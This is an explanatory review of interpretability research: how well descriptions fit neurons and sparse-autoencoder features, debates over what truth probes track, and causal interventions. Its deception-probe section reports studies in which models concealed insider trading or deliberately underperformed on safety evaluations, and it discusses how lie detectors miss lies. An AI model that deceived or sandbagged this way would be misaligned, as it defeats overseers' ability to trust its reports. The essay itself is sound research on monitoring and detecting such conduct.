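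These four features are also close to a best case. Bricken and colleagues picked them because they are easy to check, and note that it would be hard to write a similar rule for, say, text about fantasy games.

### GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2's neurons

When a concept has no convenient rule, a person or a model has to judge whether each input fits. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* uses GPT-3.5 as the judge for 300 neurons in GPT-2 XL. The researchers drew these neurons at random from those whose GPT-4-written explanations had correlation scores of at least 0.8, which puts them in the top 0.6%.

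To measure recall, the researchers had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and write a sentence containing each, then checked whether the neuron fired. To check whether the neuron also fired on words that don't fit the explanation, they searched a large body of text for passages that activate it and had GPT-3.5 judge the activating words. Any activation above zero counted as firing.

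Average recall was 0.64 and average precision was 0.50, for an F1 of 0.56. (The paper uses the two names the other way round, as Oikarinen and colleagues do.) Explanations paired with random neurons had an F1 of zero, so GPT-4's explanations do contain information about the neurons. But even though these were among the best explanations available, the neurons did not activate in about a third of the cases where they should have. The precision figure depends on how many sentences of each kind the researchers included, so it isn't an estimate of precision on ordinary text.

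Some of the errors are easy to explain. GPT-4 had described one neuron as responding to days of the week. The neuron also fires on "Google" and "Facebook" when they follow "on", and the weekdays it misses are ones that don't follow "on". Adding the preposition to the description would remove both kinds of error. Another neuron, supposedly for "small or minor changes", fires just as strongly on big or major ones. A description like "the size of a change" might fit it well. The researchers found at least six such confusions between opposites when they inspected 100 explanations by hand.

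In most cases where a neuron fired on something outside its explanation, though, the extra inputs were unrelated to the explanation and formed a separate, coherent concept. Rewording the explanation could cover them only by adding that concept with an "or". Recall was higher for explanations about the form of words, such as their spelling, than for the rest (0.78 versus 0.62).

Vague wording in the explanations also makes their fit hard to measure. One explanation is "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", and it is unclear whether a question mark that doesn't activate the neuron counts as a miss. More than 30% of GPT-4's explanations contain the phrase "related to", which is even vaguer. The researchers left ambiguous sentences out of the test, so the error rates come from the clearer cases. Precision and recall have no definite value for borderline cases until someone decides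 what such phrases include.

### Scores that a bad description can pass

These explanations fit badly, but they had correlations of 0.8 or more because of how GPT-4's scores were calculated. Each score was based on the five passages that activate the neuron most strongly and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". The top five passages all contain "2000", so the mistake is likely to show up only if a random passage contains "2001". If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five does is about 0.5%. The explanation will nearly always get a perfect score, although its recall is poor.

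Oikarinen and colleagues looked for this kind of weakness in 18 measures. They started with the correct description of a neuron, written as a list of the inputs that fit it, and damaged the list in two ways. The missing-labels test removes half of the fitting inputs at random, which makes the description too narrow. The extra-labels test doubles the list by adding random inputs that don't belong, which makes it too broad. To pass, a measure had to give the damaged description a lower score than the correct one for more than 90% of neurons, both real and simulated.

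Only five measures passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU, and the area under the precision-recall curve, which combines precision and recall over all thresholds. Precision alone failed the extra-labels test and recall alone failed the missing-labels test, as the pets neuron example suggests.

Ordinary accuracy fails both because most features fire rarely. If a feature fires on 100 passages in a million, a description that misses half of them but is otherwise perfect still has an accuracy of 0.99995, while its F1 is 0.67.

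The choice of test inputs matters as much as the choice of measure. Correlation passes when the inputs are drawn evenly from the data, but it fails the extra-labels test when they are a mixture of top and random inputs. With the mixture, making the description too broad lowered the score for only 60% of the real neurons. GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 were scored on such a mixture. For their automated scores, Bricken and colleagues instead drew half of the passages from across each feature's range of activations and used weights to offset the resulting bias. The correlations in the table above need no such correction because they come from a large sample of ordinary text.

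Oikarinen and colleagues also tried the measures on neurons whose function they already knew, such as the output neurons of a classifier, because a measure can pass both tests and still be poor. They scored each measure on how reliably it ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones, with 1 being perfect. Correlation scored highest, at 0.88. F1 and IoU scored lower, at 0.81, probably because they don't account for how strongly a neuron fires. Correlation on the top-and-random mixture scored only 0.66.

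### Silence on similar text

Recall may be low either because the description is too broad or because the feature has gaps that no sensible description would predict. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) separates these causes by not using a description.

The researchers collect the ten short passages that activate a feature most strongly, plus five more from a random draw that favours stronger activations. GPT-4.1-mini reads these 15 passages and writes ten new texts of the same kind. For a feature that fires on mentions of watermelon, the new texts include a list of sorbet ingredients and a woman's cravings during pregnancy. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. When the researchers added an automatically written description of the feature to the prompt, the new texts became less likely to activate it. They think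 this is because such descriptions are sometimes too general.

The main experiment used an SAE with about a million features, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model from Google. Of the features tested, 1,347 scored at least 0.9 on an automated test of interpretability. Most of these had high sensitivity, but 82 (6%) failed to activate on at least half of the new texts, and 23 of those (under 2% of the 1,347) failed on at least 80%. Anyone who read the activating examples of these 82 features would find a clear concept and have no reason to suspect these failures.

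To check whether the new texts were just bad imitations, human judges compared some of them with the originals without knowing which were which. They rated 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its activating examples, compared with 83% of texts that did activate it. They judged only one of the 62 failed texts to be unrelated.

Features in larger SAEs are less sensitive, meaning that they miss a larger share of similar texts. Average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 features and between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million, so the share missed roughly doubled, from 6–8% to 13–15%. The trend remained after Tian and colleagues controlled for how often features fire, and it also appeared in smaller SAEs of seven different designs. Among SAEs of the same size, those that allow more features to be active at once had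 higher sensitivity.

The true averages could well be lower. Tian and colleagues excluded 51% of the features at the smaller size and 79% at the larger, because those features fired too rarely to supply 15 examples or stopped firing when the surrounding text was cut short. The remaining features are probably simpler than average. The new texts also imitate mostly strong examples, so they provide little evidence about unusual cases.

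Sensitivity is also a measure of recall alone, so a high score is no evidence that the examples show everything the feature responds to.

### How a feature gets holes in it

One well-understood cause of these gaps is what *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) calls feature absorption. It occurs when one concept (the child) implies a broader one (the parent), as "the word is *short*" implies "the word starts with S".

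Suppose a language model represents "starts with S" with a direction p and the word "short" with a direction c, where p and c are perpendicular and have length 1. If we ignore everything else in the text, the activation vector is p on most words that start with S and p + c on "short". An SAE could have one feature for each direction. On "short", both features would fire with an activation of 1, and the reconstruction would be exact. The sparsity penalty, which is λ times the sum of the activations, would be 2λ.

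A cheaper solution keeps p for the first feature but gives the second a merged direction, d = (p + c)/√2, which also has length 1. On "short", only the second feature fires, with an activation of √2. Since √2 × d = p + c, the reconstruction is again exact, but the penalty is √2 × λ, or about 1.41λ. (The comparison assumes that all directions have length 1, as they do in the SAE of Bricken and colleagues. Without such a limit, training could reduce the penalty just by lengthening the directions and shrinking the activations.)

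The saving requires the "starts with S" feature to be inactive on "short". A single unit can easily compute this. If its encoder weights are p − c and its bias is zero, its weighted sum is 1 when the input is p, and 1 − 1 = 0 when the input is p + c. Training therefore favours a parent feature that is inactive when the child is present.

The merged direction d can replace c because "short" never occurs without its first letter. If c could also occur alone, rebuilding it would take √2 × d − p, which requires a negative activation for p, and an SAE's activations can't be negative.

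Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data built from four directions at right angles. The first was present in 25% of inputs and each of the others in 5%. When all four occurred independently, the SAE recovered them perfectly. The researchers then made the second direction occur only with the first, still in 5% of inputs. The first feature stopped firing whenever the second direction was present, and the second feature's direction became a mixture of both. At these frequencies, the first feature has a precision of 1 but a recall of 20/25, or 0.8. In the idealised arithmetic above, the hole lowers the average penalty for the pair from 0.30λ to 0.27λ, so even a modest reduction in the penalty can produce the hole.

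They found the same thing in SAEs trained on real language models. One feature in layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B looks like a detector for words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It fires on most such words but not on "short". A feature for the word "short" fires instead. Its direction contains a "starts with S" component about a fifth as large as the main feature's, but the "short" feature fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes roughly the same amount. When they removed that component, ablating the "short" feature no longer had a significant effect on the model's ability to name the first letter.

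Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including hundreds published by other researchers. No SAE feature classified first letters as well as a linear probe on the same activations, and the probe classified "short" correctly, so the language model still has the information that the SAE's feature misses. "Starts with S" may be a good description of a direction in the model even though describing the best SAE feature for it requires a list of exceptions that nobody could guess from the concept's meaning.

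Absorption may also help explain why sensitivity falls in larger dictionaries, since they have room for additional narrow features that can fire in place of broad ones. The "al-" gap in the Arabic feature looks similar, because another feature fires exactly where the main one doesn't.

Researchers have since redesigned SAEs to prevent absorption. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) assign child features to parents during training and allow a child to fire only when its parent does. A "short" feature could no longer fire in place of its parent, "starts with S". They report absorption results at least as good as those of the best earlier designs. One of those designs, the Matryoshka SAE, is also meant to keep broad features intact, but Tian and colleagues found that its sensitivity still falls as the dictionary grows.

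### How many features it takes to cover a concept

If other features fire where the main one is silent, a small group might cover a concept that no single feature does. The letter L is a simple case. One of the SAEs that Chanin and colleagues studied has a feature for words starting with a capital L and another for those starting with a lower-case l, and a probe that uses both does much better than a probe on either. (This is feature splitting, which raises the separate question of which set of features is the right one.)

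Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, automates the search for such groups in SDXL-Turbo, a model that generates images from text. Given a concept, such as "cats", the method generates pictures of it, and a segmentation model marks which patches belong to the object. ESSI then ranks the SAE's 5,120 features by how much larger their share of the total activation is on this object than on others. It trains probes on the top-ranked features to tell patches inside the object from those outside it, and selects the smallest group whose probe reaches 95% of the accuracy of a probe on all 5,120 features, up to a limit of 64.

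Baker tried this on 20 kinds of object but doesn't list how many features each one needed. For cats, fishes, frogs, rabbits, sandwiches and waterfalls, when Baker used the features to insert the object into other pictures, ESSI's scored the same to three decimal places as those from a rival method that can select at most eight. The two methods almost certainly chose the same features, so eight or fewer were enough for these six objects. For the other 14, we know only that ESSI used no more than 64. Some may need more, because ESSI also uses 64 when no smaller group reaches the target.

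The target is also easier to reach than it sounds, because it uses accuracy. Suppose an object covers 10% of the patches and the full probe is right 98% of the time. The smaller probe then needs 93.1% accuracy, which it could reach by finding only 31% of the object's patches, as long as it raised no false alarms. A group of features that meets the 95% target may therefore be much too small to define the concept, and a stricter measure such as F1 would probably require more features.

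### Where precision fails and where recall fails

Whether precision or recall is the bigger problem depends mainly on how strongly the feature is firing. Precision is worse for weak activations. The Arabic feature, for example, is right only a quarter of the time when barely active. One of the researchers on that project also rated samples from many features without knowing whether they came from the SAE or from neurons, and stronger activations matched the proposed interpretations better than weaker ones.

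Cao and colleagues describe a feature that responds mainly to words about time, such as "today" and "morning", but also fires faintly on "Republican" and "Democrat". If any activation above zero counts as firing, it fires every time a separate feature for political words does. An automated search for parent and child features therefore classified the political feature as a special case of the time feature.

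A unit that responds strongly to several concepts may still respond differently enough to tell them apart. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, listed the 80 units with the highest average activation for each of four parts of speech. About 38% of the listed neurons appeared on all four lists, compared with about 18% of the listed features from an SAE with 16,000 units. Some shared units fire at clearly different strengths for different concepts, so a well-chosen threshold or range can separate those concepts even when the unit fires for all of them.

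Raising the threshold improves precision but lowers recall. If the Arabic feature counts as firing only above 5, its precision is 98%, but it misses every Arabic token with a weaker activation. Choosing how many features an SAE allows to be active at once involves a similar trade-off. Chanin and colleagues found that SAEs with few active features tend to learn first-letter features with high precision and low recall, while those with many tend to do the reverse.

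The studies use different features, inputs and standards, so no single figure can show which error is more common. For GPT-2's neurons, with a threshold of zero, precision (0.50) was lower than recall (0.64). For strong activations of SAE features, recall is usually lower than precision. For example, a strong activation of the Arabic feature is almost always a response to Arabic script, but inactivity is much weaker evidence that the script is absent.

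## Which of several correlated properties does a representation track?

Even perfect precision and recall don't always show which property a feature tracks. If two properties always occur together in the test inputs, describing the feature by either one gives the same score. Freiesleben mentions classifiers that tell huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. If every wolf in the test photographs stands in snow and no husky does, "wolf" and "snow" fit such a classifier equally well.

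### Flies and small dark dots

Philosophers have a version of this puzzle called the disjunction problem, which Jerry Fodor made famous in the 1980s. It arises for theories in which a mental state represents whatever it carries information about. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes this tradition, in which smoke carries information about fire and a thermometer carries information about temperature. Suppose horses usually cause the thought "horse", but a cow on a dark night sometimes causes it too. The thought then reliably indicates "horse or cow on a dark night". If that is what it means, someone who sees a cow on a dark night and thinks "horse" has made no mistake.

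The standard example is a frog that snaps at flies. It snaps just as readily at small dark pellets that experimenters move past it. In a pond, nearly every small dark moving thing is a fly, so the state that triggers the tongue could represent either flies or small dark moving things.

The main theories give different answers. If the state represents what it carries information about, "small dark moving thing" fits best. If it represents what evolution selected it to detect, the answer seems to be "fly", because flies fed the frog's ancestors. Fodor objected that ancestors who snapped at small dark things ate exactly the same flies as ancestors who snapped at flies, so selection cannot favour one description over the other. On a third theory, what the state represents depends on how the frog uses it. The frog swallows and digests what it catches, which only works if the catch is edible, so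 the answer might be "food".

Experiments can settle part of this question. When researchers show the frog a pellet, it snaps, so "small dark moving thing" describes when it snaps better than "fly" does. But no such experiment settles whether snapping at a pellet is an error. That matters to anyone who claims that a feature represents truth and is sometimes wrong about it, though not to someone who only wants to know when the feature fires.

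### What examples leave open

Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, applies a similar argument to image classifiers. The usual methods require people to specify or recognise a concept through examples, but any set of examples fits many concepts. Where people see a plane, the network may be detecting a shiny tube with horizontal bars. Researchers who supply their own examples aren't limited to a fixed list of labels, as they are in network dissection, but the examples still don't determine which shared property the network detects. People can also overlook a shared property for years. In October 2026, in a passage that the blog thezvi quotes, Nick Cammarata concluded that a neuron famous for responding to cats and cars detects V shapes.

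Räz suggests two partial remedies. One is to combine different kinds of methods, such as a classifier trained on examples and a procedure that generates the image a neuron responds to most. Agreement on "plane" would be better evidence than either result alone. The other is to build synthetic datasets that label intermediate properties, such as body parts and textures, as well as the final classes.

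Synthetic data seems the more powerful of the two here. A generated picture of a plane also shows a shiny tube, so two methods can agree on "plane" and both be wrong. A researcher can test the difference directly by drawing a tube without wings, as Cammarata and colleagues drew curves without clocks.

### Harding's three conditions

Harding (2023) proposed conditions under which a pattern of activations in a language model represents a property. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, summarise them as information, use and misrepresentation. The pattern must carry information about the property, the model must use the pattern to perform its task, and it must be possible for the pattern to misrepresent the property.

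The information condition is easy to meet. According to *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, under a mild assumption, a model's representation of a sentence contains as much information about a linguistic property as the sentence itself. The representation therefore contains information about nearly everything one could infer from the sentence.

Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate the use condition with an uncle whose stock tips are always wrong. His nephew makes excellent forecasts by reversing every tip, so the tips contain the information he needs. But the nephew's forecasts aren't the uncle's beliefs, because the uncle buys stocks based on the original tips. A probe may likewise extract an accurate answer that doesn't affect what the model does.

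The misrepresentation condition rules out descriptions such as "whatever makes this feature fire", which can never be wrong. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves this condition out, on the grounds that calling something a representation or a misrepresentation explains nothing by itself.

These conditions exclude many bad candidates, but they don't settle whether the frog's state represents flies or dots. The state carries information about both, the frog uses that information, and a stray nerve signal could make the state wrong about either. Choosing between two such properties requires cases where one is present without the other.

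### Truth and its rivals

Researchers have looked for such cases most thoroughly with truth. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) give a plausible reason why a language model might represent it. True statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, so telling true from false helps to predict what comes next. They trained a one-layer model on text with this pattern. It first memorised individual facts and only much later learned to separate true statements from false ones along a direction. This explanation resembles the selection answer for the frog and has the same weakness. If reliable sources rarely contain falsehoods, tracking "the sort of thing reliable sources write" would help prediction about as much as tracking truth.

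Levinstein and Herrmann tested a type of probe introduced by Azaria and Mitchell on LLaMA 30B. They trained small networks on the model's activations for true and false statements about topics such as animals, cities and inventions, then tested them on a topic left out of training. On scientific facts, accuracy was 81–83%, depending on the layer. On negated versions of these facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", it fell to 37–41%, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised it only to 53–60%.

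They concluded that the probes had probably learned a property that coincides with truth in the training data. They listed alternatives to truth that would have done as well on the original tests, including "true and contains no negation", "true and commonly believed" and "true or asserted in textbooks".

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, tried to rule out some of these alternatives in the LLaMA-2 models. They wrote simple statements from templates, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", and included negations and opposites. Their simplest probe is the average activation vector for true statements minus the average for false ones. In the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons ("x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y") were over 95% accurate on translations of Spanish words.

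An obvious alternative is that the truth probes detect probable text. Among the plain city statements, truth has a correlation of 0.85 with the probability the model assigns to the statement. Among the negated ones the correlation is −0.63, because after "The city of Paris is not in" the model gives "France" the highest probability of any country, though it makes the statement false. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes to tell likely from unlikely endings in text that states no facts. These probes did well where truth and probability go together and worse than chance on datasets where they conflict, so probability alone cannot explain the success of the truth probes.

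Another experiment separated truth from probability less clearly. Marks and Tegmark added candidate truth directions to the model's activations for false Spanish translations and measured how far each moved the output towards the one for true statements. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction derived from city statements and their negations moved it 85% of the way, and the direction derived from likely and unlikely text moved it 70%, although the latter classifies truth poorly. They suspect this is because truth and probability correlate at 0.95 on these translations, but they list the result as unexplained. They also accept that their simple, uncontroversial statements cannot separate truth from "commonly believed" or "verifiable".

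In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) offered an explanation for the failure on negations. As Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, summarises it, a probe trained only on affirmative statements mixes two directions, one for truth in general and one whose sign depends on whether the statement contains a negation. Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. A probe that gives the two directions weights a and b then has the score

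score = a·t + b·t·p

Suppose a classifier scores statements by at + b(t·p), where t is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. On affirmative statements the score equals (a + b)t, so any positive weights separate true from false. On negated statements it equals (a − b)t, which ranks false statements above true ones if b is larger than a. For statements about cities, t·p is +1 whenever the city is in the country named, even in "Paris is not in France". Training on both affirmative and negated statements makes it possible to distinguish t from t·p, and the resulting classifier reached 94% accuracy on simple statements and 95% on more complex lies.

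### From falsehood to deception

A truth probe doesn't necessarily detect deception, because a speaker can mislead without saying anything false. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some open models reliably mislead in this way. Falsehood and deception are therefore also competing descriptions of what such a probe tracks.

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained probes to detect deception in Llama 3.3 70B. For one probe, they placed the same factual statements after an instruction to be honest and after one to be dishonest, then trained the probe to tell the two sets of activations apart. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests of the probes in which the model concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on safety evaluations.

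Jayabahu quotes AUROCs (areas under the ROC curve) of 0.96 to 0.999 for the probe. An AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen deceptive answer higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance and 0 means the ranking is completely reversed. According to the original report, the probe also caught at least 96% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found an error in how the released code set the threshold, and the 96% fell to 73.2% when they corrected it.

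Even the original figure would give low precision if deception is rare. Take a detector that catches 95% of deceptive answers and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, and suppose that one answer in a thousand is deceptive. Out of 100,000 answers:

| | Deceptive | Not deceptive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 999 | 1,094 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 98,901 | 98,906 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

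Precision is 95/1,094, or about 9%. On a test set that is half deceptive, the same detector would have a precision of 99%. To reach even 50% precision at the lower rate of deception, it could wrongly flag only about one honest answer in a thousand.

The false alarms are also evidence about what the detector tracks. If they have nothing in common, they may be noise. If most of them come from fiction, the detector may be tracking pretence, with deception as one instance of it. On a test set with 1,000 honest answers, the detector would raise about ten false alarms, which may be too few to reveal such a pattern.

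### What counts as a labelled case of deception

All these figures depend on the answers being labelled correctly. On a common definition, a model lies when it makes a false statement that it believes to be false, so the label requires knowing what the model believes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argued in 2025 that this is hard to establish. As Cooney and colleagues report the argument, a model trained to say something false may have come to believe it, or may have learned the answer as a reflex without believing it to be false. A model told to play a role may sincerely adopt the character's view.

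Datasets often define a concept with a rule. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to something it otherwise gets right. This is sensible, but it means that every lie in the data follows an instruction to deceive, so a probe that detects the instruction will find all of them.

Cooney and colleagues tried to get better evidence of belief. They trained 13 versions of two reasoning models to hold a secret and deny it, and checked the models' written reasoning for the belief. One version believes that the user is female. It uses feminine word endings when asked to translate a sentence about going to the bakery into French, but says it doesn't know the user's gender when asked directly. On these models, the three detectors that use activations or output probabilities had median balanced accuracies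 (the average of accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of 0.50 to 0.65. On the original models, detectors had scored 0.81 to 0.85 on ordinary prompted lies.

A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but the comparison favours it because the researchers had selected beliefs that show up in the reasoning. They acknowledge that the procedure is circular, since proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection.

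Researchers also disagree about which cases are lies. Cooney and colleagues hold that a model which sincerely adopts a character's false belief isn't lying. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) counts any answer that contradicts the ordinary assistant's belief as a lie, even if it agrees with the character's belief, because it can still mislead users. If a model playing a flat-earther says the Earth is flat, its answer could be honest under the first definition and a lie under the second. Measuring the model can't settle which definition is right, because the disagreement is about how to use the word "lie".

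### Pulling the properties apart

After choosing a definition, researchers can test it against an alternative by using inputs on which the two disagree. Jayabahu built a game for this purpose. The prompt gives a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should tell the truth to an ally and the opposite to a rival. With allies, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on conversations with allies could be tracking either. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

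With rivals, the two properties are exact opposites, so a probe's AUROC for detecting the truth and its AUROC for detecting the prescribed answer add up to 1. In a version of Gemma 2 9B that gave rivals a false answer every time, probes trained only on conversations with allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the truth on conversations with rivals, which means they ranked them almost perfectly backwards. Probes trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the truth was clearly still readable. These probes also had about twice as many training examples, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from separating the two properties.

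In another of Jayabahu's experiments, two probes on Llama 3.1 8B both classified every held-out ally conversation correctly, so those conversations could not distinguish the probes. On the same set of rival conversations, one probe had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986.

Von Klinski and colleagues ran similar tests on published probes. They had models answer factual questions both as a normal assistant and as one of 15 characters, such as a medieval physician. They then placed the true and false answers after the same character prompt, so that a probe could no longer use the prompt to tell them apart. Three further tests set truth against how likely the answer is, what the character believes, and whether the answer follows instructions. In the last test, the model must answer "What is 7+6?" in square brackets, and the choices are "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong brackets, and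 "[11]". The table gives AUROCs for some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

| Training data of the probe | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the character prompt | Truth against likelihood | Truth against character's belief | Truth against compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
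| Answers to "Did you lie?" (Cooney) | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false statements, plus instructions to answer wrongly (new probe) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

On the first column alone, all four probes look like reasonable truth detectors. In the last column, the three older probes mostly give the higher score to the answer that follows instructions. Only one earlier probe in the study scored above chance on that test, and it scored 0.000 on the character's belief. The new probe's perfect scores on the three rival properties are unsurprising, because von Klinski and colleagues designed its training data to separate them. Its 0.976 with the character prompt is more impressive, because its training data contained no such characters.

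Testing a probe on a second dataset can only rule out correlated properties that change between the two datasets. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained on English lies detects lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German with an AUC of 1.000, and that a detector built on one family of models works on others. This makes it very unlikely that the probe depends on particular English words. Wide transfer is sometimes offered as evidence that a probe has found deception itself, but a probe that tracked something else present with the lies in every language, such as an instruction to lie, would transfer just as well.

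In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) question whether there is a single truth direction. Their probes transferred well among five types of truth, including logical, empirical and fictional. But the probes did little better than chance (about 0.55) when a model changed its answer to please the user, or when the prompt told it to speak as a dishonest person, so that a true statement went against what the user expected. A probe trained on all the types together did well on all of them. The researchers also removed directions one at a time and found some that work for only one type.

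If directions of different generality coexist, a probe's training examples partly determine which one it finds. Similarly, Jayabahu reports that in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), the choice of honest and dishonest prompts used to train deception probes accounted for 70.6% of the variation in their AUROCs. The question of which property a model's truth representation tracks may therefore have several correct answers, one for each direction.

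### Why the tests never run out of rivals

A well-chosen input can count against a particular rival property, but no finite set of inputs can rule out every rival. Properties that match the labels on all the tested inputs can still differ on untested ones. With 20 untested inputs, there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, ways to classify them as having a property or not, all consistent with the tests so far.

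Most of these classifications are arbitrary, and the only serious alternatives are the few that someone could state in a sentence. Even these are hard to list in advance. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly against likelihood, character belief and compliance, but only 0.171 when both answers followed the character prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues infer that the probe is probably tracking something they haven't identified.

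To test whether a representation tracks truth or common belief, researchers need true statements that most people reject, some of which they can find. But no labelled test can distinguish truth from what the labellers believe to be true. That would require statements that the labels get wrong, and researchers would correct any such labels they knew about.

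## What do interventions show about necessity and sufficiency?

Precision and recall measure how well a description matches the inputs that make a feature fire, but not whether the feature affects what the network does. Harding's use condition requires such an effect, which researchers can test only by changing the feature while the network runs. In these tests, necessity and sufficiency concern how the feature relates to a behaviour, such as mentioning a bridge, rather than how a description relates to the feature. How well a feature can be described doesn't determine how much it affects the output.

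### Switching a feature off and on

Ablation tests whether a feature is necessary for a behaviour. Researchers set the feature's activation to zero, or replace it with its value on an unrelated input, and check whether the behaviour stops.

Steering tests whether a feature is sufficient for a behaviour by raising the feature's activation on inputs where it would normally be low and checking whether the behaviour appears. In the best-known example, *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. One feature responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese, Chinese and Greek, and to pictures of it. When they fixed this feature's activation at ten times its highest observed value, the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

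An interchange intervention copies an internal state from a network's run on one input into its run on another. For example, a model might add two-digit numbers by storing whether to carry a one. Adding 27 and 64 requires a carry, but adding 18 and 11 does not. If researchers copy the stored carry value from the second run into the first, the model should answer 81 instead of 91. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that give the predicted answer. This test is stricter than steering because researchers have to predict a specific output, and because the copied value is one the network produced itself.

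### Degrees of necessity and sufficiency

Few features are strictly necessary or sufficient for anything, so it helps to measure degrees of each. Judea Pearl's *Probabilities of causation* (1999) defines two such measures. The probability of necessity is the probability that, when the cause and the effect both occurred, the effect would not have occurred without the cause. The probability of sufficiency is the probability that, when neither occurred, the cause would have produced the effect.

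Suppose researchers run 100 prompts about San Francisco through a model twice, once with a bridge feature set to an ordinary strength and once with the feature ablated. Each time, they take the model's most probable answer and note whether it mentions a bridge.

| | Mention when ablated | No mention when ablated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention when on | 57 | 33 | 90 |
| No mention when on | 3 | 7 | 10 |
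| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

With the feature on, 90 answers mention a bridge, and ablating it removes 33 of those mentions. The probability of necessity is 33/90, or 0.37. With the feature ablated, 40 answers don't mention a bridge, and switching it on produces a mention in 33 of them. The probability of sufficiency is 33/40, or 0.83. Switching the feature on usually produces a mention where there was none, but most mentions would occur without it.

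In medicine, nobody can both give a patient a drug and withhold it, so a randomised trial shows only how often the effect occurs with the drug and how often without it. *Probabilities of Causation: Bounds and Identification* (2013) shows that if these rates are p and q, the probability that the effect would occur with the cause but not without it lies between max(0, p − q) and min(p, 1 − q). Dividing both limits by p gives the range for necessity, and dividing by 1 − q gives the range for sufficiency. Here p is 0.9 and q is 0.6, so the rates alone would put necessity between 0.33 and 0.44 and sufficiency between 0.75 and 1. Researchers can run each prompt through a network both ways, which removes this uncertainty. The results still depend on the choice of prompts, as precision does.

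Researchers have found small circuits that pass tests for both necessity and sufficiency in weight-sparse transformers, which are trained with most of their weights at zero.

### Erasing a concept

A concept may be spread over many directions, so ablating one feature might leave most of the concept in place. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tried to remove whole concepts from BERT. They trained a linear probe for a concept, deleted the directions it used, trained another probe on what remained, and repeated this until a probe could do no better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT could still predict words. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

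BERT's last layer has 768 dimensions, and before any deletion the model identified about 94% of words correctly. (In this version of the test it could see the word it had to predict.)

| Concept | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Word accuracy afterwards | Word accuracy after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
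| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe can detect where a phrase starts fairly well (always guessing the same answer scores 59%), yet deleting this information did not hurt BERT's performance. When BERT had to predict hidden words instead, the deletion lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, while deleting random directions lowered it by 0.3. Elazar and colleagues suggest that the model uses phrase boundaries in earlier layers. Across the six properties they tested, probe accuracy barely correlated with how much deletion hurt performance.

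The evidence is much stronger for part of speech, where random deletion did little damage, than for grammatical relations. To remove grammatical relations, the procedure deleted 738 of the 768 dimensions, and random deletion was nearly as destructive. That result is therefore little evidence about whether the model needs grammatical relations in particular.

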